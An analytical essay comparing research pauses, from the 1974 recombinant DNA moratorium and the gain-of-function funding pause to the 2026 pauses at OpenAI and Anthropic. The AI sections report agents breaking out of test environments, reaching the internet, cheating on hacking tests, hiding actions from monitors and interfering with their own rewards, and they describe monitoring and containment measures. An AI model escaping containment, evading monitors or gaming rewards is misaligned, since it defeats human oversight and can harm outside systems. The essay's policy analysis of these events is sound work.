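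However, the frequent release of new AI models could give a regulator leverage. A drug company that has won approval may not need anything more from the regulator for years, while an AI developer wants to release another model within months. If the regulator could withhold approval of the next model until the developer had finished the research it owed on the previous one, the developer would have a strong reason to finish. The regulator would not have to take a product away from people already using it.

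## What did earlier pauses for lack of knowledge achieve?

Scientists, governments and AI companies have all paused risky work because they knew too little about its dangers. The pauses differed in what people didn't know, what work they stopped, what research they did in the meantime, how long the pauses lasted and what changed when they ended.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making *recombinant DNA*. They usually put it into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory, survive in people and spread something harmful, such as genes from a virus that causes tumours.

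In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in Science that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The request was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows researchers complied, while other research in molecular biology continued.

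The letter asked researchers to wait until someone had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to start a programme of hazard experiments and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA experiments. Working groups had drafted proposals in the preceding months, but they still couldn't say how dangerous the experiments were. The participants agreed to match the precautions to the suspected danger. Most experiments could restart in suitable laboratories, and a few remained off limits. For some of the riskier experiments that were allowed, researchers would have to use bacteria too weak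 to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues in Alabama built such a strain, and the NIH approved it in 1976. The NIH issued its guidelines in June of that year, almost two years after the letter that called for the pause.

The moratorium ended because people had agreed on containment, although they still did not know how large the hazard was. Most of what they learned about the hazard came from research done after the moratorium ended. In 1977 specialists in infection met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a cause of epidemics. NIH scientists then put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the virus was far less infectious in this form than in its natural one. Between 1979 and 1982 the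 NIH relaxed its guidelines and exempted most routine experiments.

The polyoma experiment was one of the two kinds that Berg's letter had asked researchers to postpone. If researchers had put off all such work until they understood the hazard, they could not have run the test that helped them understand it. They ran it in a laboratory with the strictest containment available, so they could learn about the danger without taking much risk. The delay did little harm to medicine, since researchers had bacteria making human insulin by 1978.

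### Gain-of-function research

*Gain-of-function* experiments give an organism new abilities. The disputed ones make a virus more harmful or more contagious, usually so that scientists can learn which natural changes to watch for. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In 2014 American government laboratories had several accidents with dangerous microbes, including anthrax.

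That October the White House suspended new federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy.

Nobody knew how likely the work was to start a pandemic. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance at 0.01 to 0.1% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10% chance of starting one. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, replied that his laboratory's precautions made a pandemic far less likely than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a million.

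The NIH stopped 21 projects and later let ten of them continue. Some of the ten were about MERS, including attempts to adapt the virus to mice so that researchers could test drugs and vaccines. The pause had therefore interrupted some work that might protect people from a natural outbreak.

The NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific about a million dollars to analyse the risks and benefits, and the work was finished in the spring of 2016. Gryphon modelled how an altered virus might escape and spread, but it could mostly give only relative risks, such as how much more dangerous an accident with an altered strain would be than one with a natural strain. Laboratories hadn't kept good enough records of human error to show how often accidents happen. Even if an altered strain were known to be ten times as dangerous as a natural one, the absolute risk could be one in a thousand or one in a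 billion. Gryphon described the benefits in words because it could not quantify them.

The analysis was still useful. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advised the government during the pause, concluded from it that only a small share of gain-of-function experiments were dangerous enough to need extra oversight. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services ended the pause and began to review those experiments one at a time before deciding whether to fund them. Reviewers had to judge whether the likely benefits justified the risk and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

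The pause lasted 38 months, and Gryphon finished its report about 18 months in. Officials spent the other 20 months on recommendations and policy, and nobody learned much more about the risk in that time. The policy didn't settle the dispute either. In 2023 the advisory board called the policy's definition of dangerous research too narrow, and in May 2025 an executive order from President Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

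### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops after October 1998, although it never formally decided to halt approvals. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the products and tracing them through the food supply. Crops approved earlier stayed legal, but some countries banned those too. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a type of GM sweetcorn.

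People were unsure whether the crops would cause allergies, breed with wild plants or harm insects, and scientists studied these questions extensively. In 2010 the Commission summed up 25 years of EU-funded research, covering more than 130 projects and over 500 research groups, and concluded that GM crops are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. Much of that research came before or after the halt. The five governments had also asked for labelling and traceability, so no finding about safety would have met their condition.

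Britain did better on one question: whether farmers who used a powerful weedkiller on GM crops that could survive it would leave less food for wildlife. The government and the industry agreed that nobody would grow these crops commercially until researchers had finished large trials on working farms. Researchers split about 60 fields of each crop in half, with a GM variety on one side and a conventional one on the other. The trials cost about £6 million.

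The results, published in October 2003, showed fewer weeds, bees and butterflies in the GM beet and oilseed rape than in the conventional crops, but more in the GM maize. These differences came from the weedkillers rather than the inserted genes. In March 2004 the government accepted the maize, with conditions, and opposed the other two. But most of the conventional maize had been treated with atrazine, which the EU was about to ban, so the comparison was partly out of date. A further analysis suggested that GM maize would still have an advantage without atrazine, though a smaller one.

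Even so, hardly anyone grew the maize. Its developer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic. The dispute also continued elsewhere in the EU. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the halt had caused undue delay, but it did not rule on whether the crops were safe. The EU has since approved only one more food or feed crop for growing, a starch potato in 2010, and a court annulled that approval three years later. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to refuse an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, and more than half of them have done so.

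Those reasons help explain why the large body of evidence changed so little. Many opponents also objected to the control that seed companies would gain over farming, or saw no benefit to shoppers in a crop that tolerates weedkiller. Research on allergies and insects cannot inform a decision based on these objections.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The three older pauses each lasted months or years, while OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks. OpenAI was also trying to answer a much narrower question, which was whether it could keep its own models inside their test environments.

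On 20 July, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed its research projects one by one to decide which could safely restart.

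OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two further delays. The company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that the company never paused all research, training or products.

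During the two-week pause in training, OpenAI attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses, isolated them better from the internet and extended its monitoring. The new monitor inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. This expense is ongoing and will probably exceed that of the pause.

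The condition for restarting the large run was more demanding. OpenAI first wanted to use smaller training runs to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models were aligned. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments. The paper does not specify how much evidence of alignment was enough.

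After the July incident, and because of it, OpenAI tested models on very hard or impossible hacking tasks, leaving tempting ways to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release, never did. This is useful evidence because the result could have been bad, and OpenAI can now run the test on later models. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a model that behaves well in an imitation of a known incident may still misbehave in some other way.

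On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, another research model gained limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would restart after confirming that the gap was closed and running more attack tests on the system, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that the company would not resume training the model involved.

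OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and told the software's maintainers. It reported that the agents had found no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, though a more difficult way may exist.

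One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, so the pause also helped people outside OpenAI. The pause also showed that agents could still escape from OpenAI's environments in September, even though OpenAI had attacked and hardened them in August.

Outside checks were less complete, and OpenAI itself decided that the condition had been met. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent review of the July incident. Earlier in 2026, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, also did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*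 (2026), the evaluators had not verified the fixes by 22 October, three weeks after training restarted.

Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI thinks more pauses will be necessary as the technology develops and new problems appear.

### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Anthropic paused less than OpenAI did. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Dey also judged Anthropic's approach narrower than OpenAI's (*Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*).

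Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that after Claude's break-ins the company suspended outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. It built an automated detector that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched the records of its recent internal tests and found no escapes to outside systems in those run with its own containment tools, though models had exploited some faulty settings.

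The outside tests had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic now asks testers to keep models off the internet by default, have the model try to break out under supervision before the real test begins, and watch every run as it happens. It also asks them to confirm that the task can be done, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to go looking for other targets.

Anthropic also stopped training for several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards. Most had restarted by the end of August. Some were still paused until a person could review them or a better detector was ready. So each group of environments had its own condition for restarting, and the company could restart the safer ones without waiting for the rest.

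As ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* points out, Anthropic was still investigating at that point why its models had behaved as they did, and METR's review of its incidents was only planned, although METR's review of OpenAI's incidents had already appeared. Anthropic resumed testing with better containment but without a full explanation, much as the biologists resumed their work after Asilomar. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because the biologists published their precautions and let the NIH turn them into rules, while Anthropic decided for itself when its precautions were good enough.

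An earlier freeze probably taught Anthropic more. By the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its staff could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass inspection before reuse. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including broken tasks and tasks on which a model could earn rewards by cheating. The pause itself helped people learn, because reviewers could catch up only if the environments stopped changing. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because people dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

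Anthropic suspected that such faults had contributed to the summer's incidents. To test this, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and interfered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor the company's public models went as far. The experiment is good evidence that training on tasks with loopholes can make a model behave dangerously. It can't show how much loopholes contributed to the real incidents, because the researchers concentrated the faulty environments in the training, and Anthropic doesn't think they were the only cause. Anthropic could also have run the experiment without pausing its other work.

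In November the company announced that it was delaying the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted this delay. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

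If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, it will extend the delay. This condition is better than a fixed end date, but outsiders can't easily check whether it has been met. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competitive pressure. Neither length comes from an estimate of how long the research would take, and neither did the six months in the 2023 pause letter.

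### Why some pauses taught more than others

| Pause | Length | Condition for restarting | What people learned or built before it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Better knowledge of the hazard, or adequate containment | A scheme for matching containment to suspected danger |
| Gain-of-function funding | 38 months | A new government policy | Relative risks, and which experiments need review |
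| GM crops, EU | 5½ years | Labelling and traceability rules | Much evidence on safety, which few governments acted on |
| GM crops, British farm trials | About 4 years | Finished trials | Effects of three crops on farmland wildlife |
| OpenAI, training for release | 2 weeks | Stronger security and monitoring | Better isolation and a new monitor |
| OpenAI, September halt | 11 days | A closed gap and further attack tests | Unknown escape routes, since repaired |
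| Anthropic, outside cyber tests | About a month | New safeguards and rules for testers | A detector, and a check of past tests |

The length of a pause is a poor guide to what people learned from it. The EU's halt was the longest and did the least to settle its dispute, while OpenAI found serious flaws in 11 days. Length seems to have mattered less than whether people had a question they could answer, paid someone to answer it and had agreed to act on the result.

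The British farm trials and OpenAI's September halt had all three. Each began with a question that could have had an unwelcome answer. Researchers asked whether GM crops would leave less food for wildlife, and found that two of the three crops did. OpenAI asked whether its agents could still get out, and found that they could. The gain-of-function pause began with a question that was too large, because modelling could not make up for missing accident records. Better records would have taken years to collect, and the government could have started in 2014 without stopping the experiments.

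Funding research during a pause matters because the pause itself removes a source of knowledge. Scientists who have to stop experimenting can't necessarily switch to studying safety, and some of those stopped in 2014 were already doing safety research. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, so that the research it most needed would recover first.

The condition for ending a pause should prevent people from resuming merely because they are tired of waiting, and let them resume once they have what they waited for. Funding for gain-of-function research could resume only once a policy was in place, so it stayed frozen for 20 months after the analysis was ready. The moratorium in Berg's letter could end with either better knowledge or adequate containment, which kept it short. Accepting containment was sensible for bacteria, because weak strains and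 sealed laboratories gave good protection while the experiments continued, but it would be a mistake for a danger that nobody can contain.

The AI pauses of 2026 were well suited mainly to answering engineering questions. The companies learned where their test environments leaked and how to notice an attempted escape. They learned much less about whether they can reliably align far more capable models, which Amodei wanted more time to work on when he called on the industry to slow down. An 11-day pause can't answer that question, and nobody has yet written a test that would.

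These few cases can't prove a rule. They are well known partly because they were dramatic, and other pauses may have succeeded or failed without anyone writing about them. Some problems may also have been solved quickly because they were easy, which would have made it easier to state a clear question and a clear condition. If so, setting a clear condition for a harder problem would not make it quicker to solve.

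Nobody can observe what would have happened without the pauses. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than people had feared, so the 1974 moratorium may not have prevented any accident, and the NIH might have written its guidelines anyway. One of the 11 gain-of-function projects that stayed frozen might have caused an outbreak, given early warning of a natural one, or done neither. Researchers in Britain could compare two halves of the same field, but nobody can make that kind of comparison with a 2026 in which OpenAI and Anthropic kept going.

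The case that a pause helped is strongest when the pause uncovered a specific fault. In the September tests, OpenAI's agents found ways out of environments that the company had already hardened once, and without the tests those escape routes would have stayed open longer. OpenAI could have run the same tests while training continued, but the halt kept its most capable models from training in those environments while the company looked for weaknesses.
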